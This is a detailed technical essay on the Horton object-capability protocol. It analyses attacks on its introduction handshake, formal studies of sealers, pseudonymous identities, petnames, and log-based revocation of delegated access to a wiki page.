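S1.deliver("foo", [whoBob.seal(provideA), whoCarol])
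```

Alice asks Carol to introduce her to a page Alice can already reach. Carol makes a new stub, S4, with Alice's Who in it, and wraps it for Alice. Alice opens the gift, takes out Carol's `provide` function and reseals it for Bob. When Bob calls it with his sealed `fill`, Carol's code opens the box and passes him S4, and every step of the handshake succeeds.

Bob now has a genuine stub from Carol, and he correctly logs her as responsible for serving the page. Carol logs Alice as responsible for everything Bob does to the page. No innocent party gets the blame, because Alice has made only herself answerable for someone else's actions. She could have done this more simply by giving Bob S2, and Miller and colleagues consider the ability to take the blame oneself a feature.

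Bob may still mind. S4 doesn't show him whose name it stores, so he can't tell that Carol has never heard of him. If Carol later shuts off Alice's stubs, he loses access to the page too. Carol has a slightly better chance of noticing, because her log will contain a strange entry recording that Alice asked her to meet Alice. But there will be no such entry if Alice kept the gift through which she first received S2. The `provide` function inside that gift works more than once, so Alice can seal the function for Bob without asking Carol for anything.

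### A counterfeit Who

The handshake depends on Bob sealing `fill` with Carol's Who, but he gets that Who from Alice, along with the gift. The short published code doesn't check that it is a real Who, so any object with a `seal` method will work. Two further attacks follow from this, though they are again deductions from the code that nobody seems to have tested.

The simpler one frames Bob. Alice asks Carol for an introduction in the normal way and gets a genuine gift. She delivers it to Bob with a counterfeit Who that she has programmed herself:

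```
counterfeit.seal(bobsFill):
    aliceFill(s):
        keep s
        bobsFill(s)
    return whoCarol.seal(aliceFill)
```

When Bob calls `seal` on the counterfeit, Alice's code runs and returns a box that is properly sealed for Carol but contains Alice's function instead of his. He passes the box to Carol's `provide`. Carol opens it and calls `aliceFill` with S3. Alice keeps a copy of S3 and passes it on to Bob, so everything appears to work. From then on she can send abuse through S3, and Carol will log it under Bob's name. In the JavaScript version, the names in the logs come from each party's Who, so the counterfeit can also supply the name "Carol" for Bob's log.

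Alice can also frame Carol, even if Bob checks that he has Carol's real Who. As before, she sends Bob that Who with a `provide` function of her own, and receives his `fill` in a box that only Carol can open. While Bob waits, she sends the box to Carol through S2 as if it were a gift, together with a counterfeit Who. Carol's code opens the box, finds Bob's `fill` and treats it as a `provide` function. It then calls `seal` on the counterfeit Who, which returns Alice's false stub instead of a box, and passes the stub to `fill`. This puts the false stub in Bob's `result`, and Bob stores Carol's genuine Who next to it.

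Bob and Carol could stop both attacks by accepting a Who only if a sealer maker they trust created it. Alice's code would then never run during sealing, so in the attack on Bob she couldn't swap the contents of the box. In the attack on Carol, Bob would get a sealed box where he expected a stub. The delivery would fail, but Alice wouldn't control what he thinks is Carol's page. If each Who were a public key sent over a network, Bob would seal the box with his own software, so the counterfeit would have no code to run.

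The Scala version by Terse Systems has a partial defence: it gives gifts and `fill` boxes different types, so the compiler rejects a program that presents one as the other. This blocks the trick with Carol's code but doesn't by itself guarantee that a Who is genuine. The paper's explanation assumes that all references to Carol's Who lead to the same object, which would rule out both attacks. The attacks are therefore better seen as gaps in the teaching code than as a refutation of the protocol, but anyone who copies that code should know about them.

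### What a successful handshake leaves open

Even with genuine Whos, the handshake establishes only that Carol supplied the stub, not that the stub leads to the object Alice described. Suppose Alice has access to two of Carol's pages, a practice page and the front page of the wiki. She tells Bob that he can try out his corrections on the practice page, but introduces him to the front page instead. All the checks pass. Bob's service fills the front page with test edits, and Carol's log correctly records them as Bob's.

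Bob's best evidence is the entry at S1, which shows that the message came from Alice. The entry also records the message's name and perhaps its arguments, but Horton provides no description of the page for Bob to compare with what he received. An application could add one, for instance by having Bob's service request the page's title before editing the page. The title would come from Carol, and Bob could hold her responsible if it were wrong.

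As at first contact, the handshake also doesn't show who "Carol" is. If her Who is new to Bob, Alice could have created it herself. Miller and colleagues therefore say that Bob and Carol can blame each other, rather than Alice, for what P3 and S3 log only if each comes to know that the other is independent of Alice. Until then, a cautious Bob would treat bad service from Carol as possibly Alice's doing.

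Lastly, Bob can't see what Carol writes down. The relay shows that his stub may contain somebody else's name, and Carol could log his requests under any name regardless.

### Why Bob may falsify his own log

Miller and colleagues accept that last possibility on purpose. They write that Bob can record bad data, "fooling himself into blaming the wrong party". They want to prevent attacks in which Alice corrupts somebody else's log. Bob uses his log to decide whose requests to accept and whose services to use. If he blames Carol for something that Alice did, he may stop dealing with Carol for no reason, but he hasn't made Carol's log or anyone else's less accurate.

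To prevent this, each entry would have to contain something Bob couldn't have made up, such as Carol's signature. Bob could then show the entry to Dave as proof of what Carol did, and Carol couldn't deny it. This is non-repudiation, which Miller and colleagues say they want to avoid, citing work by Aumann and Rabin on deniable authentication. Auditors often want non-repudiation, but it adds a risk for parties who only need to protect themselves.

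The handshake fits this aim well because its evidence is good only for the person who took part. Bob is convinced that S3 came from Carol because he knows that he didn't call `fill` himself. Dave doesn't know that, and since Bob made both `fill` and `result`, he could have put any stub there and claimed that it came from Carol.

A signature would have been the more obvious way to stop Alice framing Carol. Sealers can provide something like one. If the owner keeps the sealing half private and publishes the unsealing half, anyone can open a box but only the owner can have made it. Swasey and colleagues derive specifications for both signing and encryption from their specification of sealing. If Carol signed S3 in this way and then sealed it for Bob, he could check that it came from her without calling her. But he could also show the signed box to others, who would then know that Carol had issued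 the stub. An additional exchange between Bob and Carol avoids this, but it is worthwhile only to those who accept the Horton paper's position on non-repudiation.

### Formal analyses of sealers

The paper's security argument is informal. Miller and colleagues show how two simpler designs fail and why the final one resists the same attacks. They don't define what it means for the new path to attribute responsibility "sensibly" or prove that no other attack exists. No formal analysis of Horton appears to have been published since. The formal work described in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) includes Murray's 2010 thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, and the logic of Swasey and colleagues, both of which concern object-capability patterns in general.

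Researchers have studied the sealers that Horton depends on, and the results matter for anyone who wants to run it on several machines. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* examines an implementation that Marc Stiegler wrote in E. The sealer and unsealer share a slot that can hold one item. Calling a box puts its contents in the slot. The unsealer empties the slot, calls the box it was given and returns whatever the slot then contains.

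Murray modelled this in CSP, a notation for describing programs that run at the same time, and used the tool FDR to search for sequences of events that break the rules. In his test, Alice has the unsealer, Bob has a box containing a valuable object, and neither should be able to get the object alone. FDR at first found a violation in the model of a single-threaded language, but it required Alice to return from one call before finishing another, which such languages don't allow. Once Murray excluded that behaviour, the property held.

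In the model of an operating system, where objects run concurrently, the property failed. Alice calls the unsealer and passes it a reference to herself in place of a box. After the unsealer has emptied the slot, but before it looks inside, Bob happens to call his own box. The unsealer finds the valuable object in the slot and gives it to Alice.

The same race would let Alice frame Bob under Horton if Carol's Who and Be used these sealers and ran concurrently (this is another deduction). Alice seals her own function for Carol and keeps the box. She then delivers Carol's gift to Bob as usual. Carol's `provide` starts to open Bob's `fill` box, which puts `fill` in the slot. If Alice calls her own box at that moment, her function replaces `fill`. Carol then reads the slot and calls Alice's function with S3, which gives Alice a stub in Bob's name. Alice needs good timing, but she chooses when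 to deliver the gift and can call her box as often as she likes.

Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, confirmed Murray's result with a different tool and then carried out the attack on the sealers in running code. Their code used the part of E that sends messages without waiting for replies. One process created a real box and a fake one, each with a different sealer. A second process called the real box while the unsealer was working on the fake one, and the unsealer revealed the secret "in negligible time". Stefan and Mitchell state that the attack does not extend to full E, which has sealers built in.

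In their repair, a box writes a reference to itself in the slot along with its contents, and the unsealer checks that this is the box it was asked to open. The tool found no violation in the repaired version. In Horton, Carol would find a reference to Alice's box where she expected Bob's, and stop. The JavaScript version of Horton avoids the problem by looking up each box in a private table instead of using a shared slot.

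These searches cover small models with a fixed set of objects. Murray also points out that his model can't easily detect attacks in which someone calls an object again before it has finished an earlier call. He cites a real flaw of this kind that Wagner reported in a sealer in 2008. This limitation matters for Horton because its handshake consists of nested calls. The attack that frames Carol with a counterfeit Who happens entirely while Bob is waiting for `provide` to return.

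A proof would be stronger than a search, and the tools for writing one exist. Sumii and Pierce, in *A Bisimulation for Dynamic Sealing*, define a small programming language with sealing built in, and a method for proving that no surrounding program can tell two pieces of code apart. Swasey and colleagues developed a logic that is closer to what a proof about Horton would need. It handles functions that carry private data and variables that change, both of which Horton's `wrap` and `unwrap` use, as well as concurrent code, which a networked version would use. They checked their proofs with Coq, a program that verifies each step.

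Someone would still have to write down what the logs are supposed to guarantee. A reasonable guarantee is that if Carol follows the protocol and her log names Bob, either Bob's side sent the request or Bob gave somebody else the means to send it. The published code doesn't satisfy even this when Alice can supply a counterfeit Who, so a proof would have to include the missing check.

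## Alice keeps the responsibility, or invents Bob

Carol's log can lead her to complain to the wrong person even if nobody attacks the handshake. Alice may let Bob use the page but remain responsible for what he does. Or Bob may be a second identity that Alice made for herself. Horton works as designed in both cases, so Carol needs information beyond the log to decide whose access to suspend.

### Handing over Alice's own stub

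Suppose Alice runs an editing business and Bob is a freelancer. Carol has an agreement with Alice and has never heard of Bob. Alice wants Bob's service to correct the page, and she is willing to answer for the result. As Miller and colleagues point out, nothing forces her to ask Carol for an introduction, because she can give Bob her own stub, S2. With the published functions, she could do it like this:

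```
gift = wrap(S2, whoBob, beAlice)
S1.deliver("foo", [gift, whoAlice])
```

Alice wraps the stub herself, so Bob's code sends her the request to fill in the result, and P3 stores her Who. B's requests then go directly from Bob to Carol. Carol logs them under Alice's name because that is the name in S2. Bob logs Alice as responsible for serving the page.

This appears to be the technique that Miller and colleagues list on their download page as "Alice frames Alice poorly". They write that it puts Bob and Carol in direct contact while both still blame Alice, even in a naive distributed implementation. They take this to show that the route a message takes between machines can be separate from who is responsible for it. They also say that the technique "has problems", which they don't name, and they mark the demonstration as not ready yet.

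The published code suggests at least one possible problem. P3 now contains Carol's stub but Alice's Who. Suppose B shares the page with Dave. Bob's code asks S2 for an introduction and gets a gift from Carol, but passes it on with Alice's Who. Dave therefore seals his `fill` function for Alice, so Carol can't open the box and the delivery fails. The same mismatch stops B from sending Carol a capability, because P3 requests a gift that only Alice can open. B can send the page little more than plain text, and only if the code includes the repair for any number of arguments.

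Alice also has no log of Bob's requests, because they don't pass through any of her objects, but she will have to answer for them. She can't take S2 back either. If she asks Carol to shut it off, she loses her own access through it.

### Forwarding Bob's messages

Alice can instead stay between the two. She writes an ordinary object, F, that passes every message on to her proxy for the page, and shares F with Bob as an object of her own:

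```
B -> P3 -> S5 -> F -> P2 -> S2 -> C
```

S5 is a stub that Alice makes for Bob. Each half of this path is a normal Horton connection, with matching stubs and Whos, so the failures above don't occur. Bob holds Alice responsible for the service he gets from F, and Carol holds her responsible for the requests that reach S2. Alice's log at S5 shows which of those requests came from Bob, so she can raise any problems with him. She can also shut off S5 without losing her own access, or program F to forward requests to read the page and refuse requests to change it.

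This fits what Miller and colleagues call "Alice frames Alice well", another demonstration they mark as not ready. They say it avoids the other technique's problems, but that a naive distributed version "still leaves Alice in the middle". In that version, each request crosses between parties twice instead of once, Bob loses access when Alice's machine is off, and Alice can read everything that passes.

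A simple forwarder also gives away some of the responsibility Alice meant to keep. Suppose B asks the page to notify one of Bob's objects whenever the text changes. F receives a proxy for that object and passes it to P2, which requests an introduction, as proxies normally do. Bob's side then makes a stub for Carol, and the notifications travel directly between Carol and Bob under their own names. If Alice wants to remain responsible for everything, F has to wrap every capability that passes through it, in either direction, in another forwarder.

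The relay from the attacks on the handshake gives a third result, in which Carol makes a new stub in Alice's name and Alice gets Carol to supply it to Bob:

| What Bob receives | Bob holds responsible for the service | Carol holds responsible for the requests | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, through a normal introduction | Carol | Bob | direct |
| S2, wrapped by Alice | Alice | Alice | direct |
| A new stub in Alice's name, through the relay | Carol | Alice | direct |
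| Access to Alice's forwarder | Alice | Alice | through Alice |

### Why Alice may keep the blame

Miller and colleagues call this possibility "a feature, not a bug" because it lets Alice delegate authority and retain full responsibility. In the editing business, for example, Carol may prefer to complain to the firm she dealt with, and Alice may prefer not to reveal whom she employs.

There is also a practical reason not to forbid it. In the mailing-list exchange *A thought on principals*, Shapiro (2025) asked whether an audit could identify a user by a label on the collection of capabilities the user reaches by logging in. Karp replied that people can share their login credentials, so the label shows whom to hold responsible, not who acted. He added that nobody can stop such sharing: "If you block delegation, people share credentials." He thinks a system can at best warn people that a delegation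 violates policy. Under Horton, the equivalent of sharing a password would be for Alice to give Bob her Be object. He could then open every box sealed for her, which is far more than access to one page.

In the same exchange, Ben Laurie remarked that auditors don't want to hear that nobody can know for certain who made a computer do something. Karp thought auditors just want someone to blame. Another participant, Raoul Duke, objected that he didn't want to be blamed for something done with his stolen credentials. Karp asked whether Duke shouldn't be blamed if he had clicked on a phishing link, and Duke answered that such tricks probably fool even security professionals.

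Duke has a point if blame means guilt. Carol can suspend Alice's requests without deciding whether Alice lent S2 to Bob or a virus took it from her, but a fine or a dismissal would require evidence that Horton doesn't collect.

### A Bob who does not exist

Now suppose Alice wants to vandalise the page without losing her access to it. She makes a new pair of Who and Be objects and introduces the new party to Carol:

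```
(whoBob, beBob) = makeIdentity("Bob")
gift = S2.intro(whoBob)
S3   = unwrap(gift, whoCarol, beBob)
```

Alice doesn't need to forge anything, because the gift is for whoever holds Bob's Be, and she holds it. Carol's log will show that Alice introduced Bob and that Bob then filled the page with abuse. If Carol shuts off S3 but not S2, Alice can immediately make another identity and start again.

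Carol's defence is to keep blaming Alice for whatever Bob does until she knows that Bob is independent of Alice. Miller and colleagues write that once Carol believes Bob is not a pseudonym, she should shut off his stubs and leave Alice's access alone. Until then, Alice gains nothing by inventing Bob, because his abuse makes her lose S2 as well.

The rule can harm honest introducers. If Bob is a real stranger who turns out to be a vandal, Alice may lose her access over something she didn't do. This gives her a reason to be careful about whom she introduces, and perhaps not to introduce strangers at all. Miller accepts the principle. In the exchange that Shapiro started, he listed an introducer's responsibility for the people she introduces alongside the caller's and the called party's responsibility. He thought most people consider only the caller's.

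The rule also explains the remark in Miller and colleagues' May 2007 draft that misattribution "would not matter" without evidence that Bob is separate from Alice. If Alice sends abuse through a real Bob's stub, Carol still reaches the right party by distrusting the name in her log.

The remark, which the published paper leaves out, holds only while Carol doesn't know who Bob is. Suppose she meets him a month later and learns that he is a real person with no connection to Alice. If she then rereads her log, the old entries will look like proof that Bob vandalised the page, though he is innocent. A system that expects its users to get to know each other therefore has to keep Alice away from S3 from the beginning, even while the names mean little to them.

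### The same name is not the same person

Horton gives Carol a name that stays the same. If two requests arrive through stubs that store the same Who, she can treat both as one party's responsibility, even if they arrive a year apart. A stranger with a different Who can't pass for Bob in her records just by using Bob's label, provided her software compares Whos rather than labels.

She can't tell from the name how many people are behind it. Alice can make as many Whos as she likes, and a whole office can share one Be. According to notes in the Authority Delegation Garden Patch, Miller used Bitcoin in a keynote to make a related point about secure names. A Bitcoin account belongs to whoever knows its private key. Nobody else can produce that key, so the account resists impersonation without a central register. But one person can open a thousand accounts that all resist impersonation equally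 well.

Carol still benefits from stable names. If Bob has made useful edits for a year, he has a good record that he would lose by misbehaving, while a new identity has no record to lose. Carol could let established names change the front page and confine new ones to the practice page. Alice could build a good record for an invented Bob, but she would have to do a year of useful work first.

### Where evidence of independence can come from

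Miller's keynote described several forms of intermediation, in which parties deal with each other through someone or something else. The Authority Delegation Garden Patch notes on the talk mention arrangements with two, three and four parties, and then Horton. These forms differ in how much Carol can learn about Bob.

With two parties, the sender and the receiver each keep their own log. The notes give SCoopFS as the example. *Not One Click for Security* (Karp, Stiegler and Close, 2009) describes it as a system for sharing files with other people and among one's own machines that authenticates and encrypts without asking users to make security decisions separately from their ordinary work. If the two logs disagree, nobody can tell which is right. This matters little to Carol, who acts on her own log, but her log also doesn't show whether Bob and Alice are the same person. Direct contact with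 Bob helps only if it happens outside Alice's reach. If Bob gave Carol his Who in person before Alice mentioned him, and the introduction carries the same Who, Carol knows that Alice didn't invent him.

With three parties, one introduces the other two, who are strangers. Miller's example was the Uber that had picked him up that morning, driven by someone he had never met. Uber, the ride-hailing company, plays Alice's part by telling the driver and the passenger enough to recognise each other. The notes give the passenger's question as "Is this the Bob that Uber meant to introduce me to?" Horton's handshake settles the same question about Carol's page, but it too leaves open whether the introducer is honest. The notes call the third party's independence "questionable". A passenger can probably accept this because Uber is easy to find and has a business to lose. If Carol knows as much about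 Alice, she can let strangers in on Alice's word and hold Alice responsible, but she is relying on Alice's reputation and still knows nothing about Bob's.

The four-party form adds vouchers who know Bob through separate channels. The notes' example is Secure Scuttlebutt, a decentralised social network in which a name gains support from several social connections instead of one authority. The developers' principles leave it to users to detect Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities. Scuttlebutt relies on each user's choice of whom to follow because the developers consider people much better than computers at spotting spam.

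If Dave also knows Bob by the same Who, Carol has a second source, but it may not be independent of Alice. Alice could have invented Dave too, along with any number of others who vouch for Bob, or Dave may be real and know Bob only because Alice introduced them. So Carol can't just count the people who vouch for Bob. She has to trace each one back to somebody whose independence she has established in some other way, starting with people she already knows. Even then, the evidence shows only that Bob exists apart from Alice, and he could still be working for her.

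In the keynote, Miller proposed charging strangers for first contact when they have nobody to vouch for them. According to the notes, he cited Petmail, an earlier messaging system that made unknown senders solve a CAPTCHA for each message, but he thought advances in AI had already made CAPTCHAs largely ineffective. He preferred stamps that cost money, partly because the payment compensates the recipient. Carol could apply the idea to introductions by asking each new party for a deposit. Alice could still invent Bob, but she would have to pay a deposit each time. The notes list admitting complete strangers as an unsolved problem.

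### Petnames

Carol also needs to see what she knows about Bob when she reads her log. A Who is an object, or a long key if the parties use cryptography, and neither means anything to a person. Whoever makes the Who supplies the label that the JavaScript version prints, so Alice could give her invented party the name of a colleague Carol trusts, and the two would look alike in the log.

The 2007 draft suggested that future versions of Horton support petnames, which are names that each user privately assigns to other parties. *Pet Names*, a repost of the central passage of Marc Stiegler's *An Introduction to Petname Systems* (2005), distinguishes petnames from keys and nicknames. A key is unique but may be impossible to remember. A nickname is what the key's owner would like others to use, and anyone can copy it. A petname is the name the user chooses for the key. For one person using one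 application, petnames and keys correspond one to one, so the software can show the petname wherever it would otherwise show the key.

In the comments on iang's 2005 post about the paper, a reader asked whether this was security by obscurity, since it relied on a name known only locally. Stiegler answered that attackers can often guess a petname. The protection comes from displaying petnames differently from nicknames, so users can tell which names they wrote themselves.

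With petnames alone, Carol would have no name for a party she has just met. *Petnames* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller, Larson and colleagues, 2025) adds edge names, which are names that one's contacts give to others. In its example, Ben gets a call from a number he hasn't saved. His phone shows "Alyssa ⇒ Jane Nym" and, in smaller text, "Faculty ⇒ Dr. Nym". He has saved both his friend Alyssa and the university's faculty directory, so two sources he chose himself identify the caller, and he answers. Later he gets a call from a pizza shop that none of his contacts have named. Caller ID proposes "Pizza Piano", but Ben has dealt with another branch, so the phone shows "Pizza Piano.2". He believes the caller because the shop only wants to replace the olives, and he can't see why anyone would fake that.

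The same display would suit Carol's log well, although nobody seems to have built it into Horton. It could look like this:

| Label in Carol's log | What lies behind it | Whom Carol would hold responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice ⇒ Bob | only Alice has named this Who | Alice |
| Alice ⇒ Bob, Dave ⇒ Robert | Alice and Dave have both named it | Bob, if Dave knows him independently of Alice |
| Bob | Carol has given it a petname | Bob, if she checked before naming him |

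The parts exist for at least one platform. Tallon, Lemmer-Webber and Farmer (2025), in *Implementation of a Petnames System in an existing chat application*, added petnames to Goblin Chat, which is built on Spritely Goblins. Frederickson is writing his version of Horton for the same platform. Carol still has to do the checking herself, however. If she saves the identity Alice invented as "Bob" because the name looked familiar, her log will no longer remind her that only Alice ever vouched for him.

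## A vandalised wiki page: logs, revocation and longer chains

Carol's log matters most after something has gone wrong. In Miller and colleagues' example, Bob abuses a wiki page that Alice introduced him to, and Carol revokes his access but not Alice's. The example involves only one introduction. Adding a second shows how much of a chain the logs preserve, and what happens to the rest of the chain when Carol removes one link.

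Suppose Alice's editor sends the page to Bob's proofreading service, B, as before. B passes the page to Dave's spelling checker, D, and Dave replaces the text with abuse. Nobody seems to have published a run like this, so the account below is derived from the published code, with the repair that lets a proxy carry plain text.

### The four logs

B reaches D through Bob's proxy P6 and Dave's stub S6. When B sends D the message "check" with the page as its argument, P6 asks S3 to introduce Dave. Carol makes a stub for him, S7, and Dave's side builds the proxy P7 around it. Three paths now lead to the page:

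```
A -> P2 -> S2 -> C     Alice's access
B -> P3 -> S3 -> C     Bob's access
D -> P7 -> S7 -> C     Dave's access
```

By the time the abuse appears, the four parties have eight log entries between them, numbered here in the order the published code would write them.

| Whose log | Order | Where | What happened | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 2 | P1 | "foo" goes out | Bob, for serving it |
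| Bob's | 3 | S1 | "foo" comes in | Alice, for making it |
| Bob's | 5 | P6 | "check" goes out | Dave, for serving it |
| Carol's | 1 | S2 | a request to introduce Bob comes in | Alice, for making it |
| Carol's | 4 | S3 | a request to introduce Dave comes in | Bob, for making it |
| Carol's | 8 | S7 | "replaceText" comes in | Dave, for making it |
| Dave's | 6 | S6 | "check" comes in | Bob, for making it |
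| Dave's | 7 | P7 | "replaceText" goes out | Carol, for serving it |

Carol can trace the chain of introductions without asking anyone. Entry 8 names Dave, entry 4 shows that Bob introduced him, and entry 1 shows that Alice introduced Bob. Carol has all three entries because every new stub for her page has to come from her.

Carol should record the stub and the object in each log entry, as well as the name. If Alice had also introduced Dave, he would have two stubs with the same Who, and an entry containing only his name would not show which introduction gave him the access he used.

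The other three logs show why the introductions took place. Carol's log doesn't contain "foo" or "check", because those messages never went to her. Someone who read all four logs could see that Alice had asked for proofreading and Bob for a spelling check, and that neither had sent Dave a message called "replaceText". But only the times connect entry 4 to entry 5. On a service with hundreds of introductions a minute, an investigator would want a shared request number, which the published code doesn't have.

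### Whether the full chain is available

In their May 2007 draft, Miller and colleagues wrote that Horton "makes the full chain of responsibility available, something ACL systems do not do". The published paper omits this sentence without explanation. Bill Frantz, the contributor who cited Horton in *Do capabilities work?*, made a similar claim but limited it to a chain "at the level of identified objects".

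The comparison with ACLs is fair. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues that Karp edits, describes a Linux machine on which a file's owner adds a stranger to its ACL because a colleague asked her to. The log records that the owner changed the list but not that the colleague requested it, which is the information Carol's entry 4 provides. Without that record, the owner has nobody to hold responsible if the stranger misuses the file.

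The word "full" is harder to defend, because Carol's log contains the full chain of introductions, but the chain of people behind a request may continue past the last name in it. Suppose that Bob doesn't introduce Dave, but lets him submit corrections to B, which then writes them into the page. Carol's log will show that Alice introduced Bob and that Bob vandalised the page, but it won't mention Dave. The same happens if Bob gives Dave a forwarder or Bob's own stub.

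To follow it further, she needs Bob's log, in which he can write whatever he likes. In the exchange Shapiro started, Miller said that Horton already supports auditing if the auditor is willing to believe each party's "repudiatable records", which the party could have made up. That condition is hard to meet when the auditor suspects one of the parties. The published paper omits the sentence, which is probably an improvement.

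### Where each party can apply a policy

Three comments in the published code mark where a party can add its own rules. They read "check and log", which suggests that the programmer can refuse a request as well as record it. The draft's comments mostly suggested logging, for example "log Alice delegating to Bob".

| Label | Where it is | What the code knows at that point | What a party could do |
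|---|---|---|---|
| LA | in a proxy, before a message goes out | who will serve it, the message and its arguments | stop using a party's services |
| LB | in a stub, before a message reaches the object | who is asking, the message and its arguments | block a party, or let it read but not write |
| LC | in a stub, during an introduction | the introducer, the newcomer and the object | refuse, or ask for a reason |

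In the vandalism case, Bob could have used LA in P6 to keep B from sending Dave anything. Carol could have used LB in S7 to accept "getText" from Dave but hold back "replaceText" until she had looked at it. She could also have used LC in S3 to refuse to let Bob introduce anyone.

If LA and LB are used to stop requests, their placement matters. P6 requests the introduction from Carol before it reaches LA. If Bob's rule then refuses to send "check", Carol has already made S7 and logged an introduction that never reached Dave. LB runs after the receiver has opened the gift, so a party Bob has blocked can still make Bob's code call the function inside it. Moving LA and LB to the top of their methods would avoid both problems.

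If Carol refuses the delegation at LC, Bob can still forward Dave's edits under his own name, so refusing may only keep her from learning Dave's. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp recommends asking people not to delegate, or to follow a policy when they do, and having them justify exceptions. Carol could record the justification at LC, next to the two names.

Renshaw and Varda (2015) reached a similar view while building sharing into Sandstorm, an open-source platform for running web applications on one's own server. They concede that a barrier can prevent accidents, because a trusted colleague may not realise that a document is sensitive. A warning at LC would also deal with that case, and Carol would still learn whom Bob had given access.

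### Cutting off one party

Once Carol has restored the page, she has to decide whom to cut off. Miller and colleagues' rule about pseudonyms, applied to a longer chain, suggests that she should work up from Dave until she reaches someone she knows is separate from the people further up.

| What Carol knows | Whom she holds responsible | Stubs she closes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and Dave could both be Alice | Alice | S2, S3 and S7 |
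| Bob is independent of Alice, but Dave could be Bob | Bob | S3 and S7 |
| Dave is independent of both | Dave | S7 |

In the last case, Alice and Bob notice nothing. Their requests go through S2 and S3, which are separate objects from S7.

The short published code contains no off switch, so Carol has to add one. The obvious design is to put a switch in each stub, as in a caretaker, but the code creates a new stub every time somebody sends the page. If Carol switches off S7 and B later sends D the page again, S3 makes Dave a new stub that works.

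A list of blocked parties is more reliable. Carol's stubs would look up their stored Who in the list before doing anything, so a new stub for Dave would be useless from the start. The check has to be in two places:

```
# in deliver, and again in intro
if whoBlame is blocked for this object:
    refuse
```

Introductions don't go through `deliver`, so if Carol checked only there, a blocked Bob couldn't edit the page directly, but he could still ask S3 to introduce a second identity of his and edit through that. Without the words "for this object", Dave would lose the practice page along with the front page, which might be more than Carol intended.

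Bob has much less control over what happens to Dave. He can shut off P6 and stop using the spelling checker, but Dave's path to the page doesn't pass through anything of Bob's. Bob can't take back his introduction of Dave, and the published code has no message for asking Carol to do it. If he asks her some other way, she can at least use entry 4 to check that the request is reasonable. Bucci and colleagues point out that the owner of the Linux file would have to rely on memory to know whether the colleague had any say over the stranger's access.

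### Why closing Bob's stub leaves Dave connected

When Bob introduces Dave, S3 runs the line that makes a stub:

```
S7 = makeStub(beCarol, whoDave, C)
```

The last argument is the page itself, so S7 has no reference to S3, and closing S3 doesn't affect S7. Terse Systems' Scala version also passes the new stub the object that the old one serves. Miller and colleagues don't discuss what happens to later introductions when Carol cuts off somebody's access, so the conclusion about S7 is a fairly direct inference from the code.

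The design is practical because each of Dave's requests crosses only once from his side to Carol's, however many people stand between him and Alice, and Bob's machine can be off. But if Bob expects Carol to suspend him, the design also lets him introduce five invented parties beforehand and keep making requests through their stubs.

For this reason, Karp (2026), in *Delegation technologies*, insists that revoking a delegation must also revoke everything delegated from it. How a system finds those later delegations depends on the technology. A certificate can carry its own chain, while a system that exchanges one opaque token for another keeps the chain in a table at the point of exchange. Carol is in the latter position, because she makes every stub. She would have to record, for each new stub, the stub that requested it:

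```
# in S3's intro method
S7 = makeStub(beCarol, whoDave, C)
children[S3].add(S7)

close(stub):
    switch stub off
    for each child in children[stub]:
        close(child)
```

Closing S3 would then close S7 and any stubs that Dave had obtained for others, while S2 stayed open. Carol could rebuild the table from a log that identifies stubs as well as parties, but if she keeps the table separately, she can delete old log entries without losing track of who gave whom access.

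Dave may also receive access from more than one person. Sandstorm handles this case, as Renshaw and Varda show with a shared code repository. The owner gives one colleague permission to read it and another permission to read and write, and both pass all their permissions to the same third person. When the owner stops sharing with the second colleague, the third person can no longer write but can still read through the first colleague's share. The second colleague's share stays on record but no longer carries any permissions.

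Horton would give a similar result if Carol used the table above, since Alice's and Bob's introductions would each produce a stub for Dave, and closing S3 would close only one of them. Reusing stubs so that the same page always reaches Dave as the same object would complicate this, because one stub would then have two introducers. Carol should close that stub only when neither introduction is still valid.

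### When Carol would not want a cascade

People sometimes lose their access without having done anything wrong. Karp (2020), in *VCs*, gives the example of a boss who leaves. If everything the boss had delegated were revoked, nobody could get any work done. Database designers met the same problem. According to Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, the original model had only cascading revocation, which deleted all the grants a user had made unless somebody else's grant also supported them. Their model adds a form that doesn't cascade.

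In 2020, Karp suggested that a company should hold an employee's capabilities in an agent it controls and give the employee access to the agent. When Bob leaves, the company cuts him off from the agent and his delegations survive. In *Question about a capability pattern*, Karp (2022) raised an objection to this sort of arrangement. While Bob is still the manager, he must be able to tell the agent to delegate to his staff, and some of the supposed staff could be Bob himself. He may have honest reasons for delegating to himself, such as running a program with only part of his access. After he leaves, somebody has to work out whether that program is a service the department needs or a back door.

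Rob Meijer proposed in the same discussion that whoever gave Bob his access should inherit the delegations Bob had made and decide which to keep. Karp liked the idea and accepted that it would take human judgement. John Kemp worried that without automatic revocation, the cleanup wouldn't happen reliably, and Karp recalled fired employees whose badges still worked months later.

When Meijer raised the idea again in 2026, Karp replied that a person upstream rarely knows whom others have delegated to, so it is hard to do anything except revoke everything. Horton has an advantage over many systems here because Carol has a name for every party under Bob. In that discussion, which was about the interface of Endo, a distributed capability system, Miller said he preferred "transitive selective revocation, like SCoopFS and Horton". His colleague Kris Kowal put more emphasis on revoking the whole chain,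 which Miller granted was arguably simpler for users. Miller expected the selective version to take much longer, but Kowal thought both would come soon. The short Horton code is already selective, but Carol has to add the table to make it transitive.

A list of names doesn't by itself tell Carol which ones to keep. Miller said of a different design in Karp (2026), in *Group delegation*, that being able to revoke each holder separately is of little use to someone who has no information for choosing between them. Carol does have some basis for choosing. If Bob has been vandalising pages, she could close every stub below his except those of parties she knows to be independent of him, and let the others apply again through someone else. That seems better than closing or keeping them all. If he has only retired, she could keep all the stubs and watch the unfamiliar names for a while.

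### Passing on less access

Suppose Alice had been more careful and wanted Bob to read the page but not change it. Passing on less authority than one holds is called attenuation, and capability programmers usually do it with a wrapper. In the discussion Karp started, Chris Hibbert described it as a trivial matter of wrapping an object one has permission to read and write, and passing on an object that only allows reading.

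Under Horton, requests from such a wrapper reach the page through S2, under Alice's name. The forwarder Alice used to keep the blame works the same way, but there she took the blame deliberately, while here she only wanted to limit Bob's access. If Bob finds a way to misuse the wrapper, for example by requesting the page ten thousand times a second, Carol will complain to Alice.

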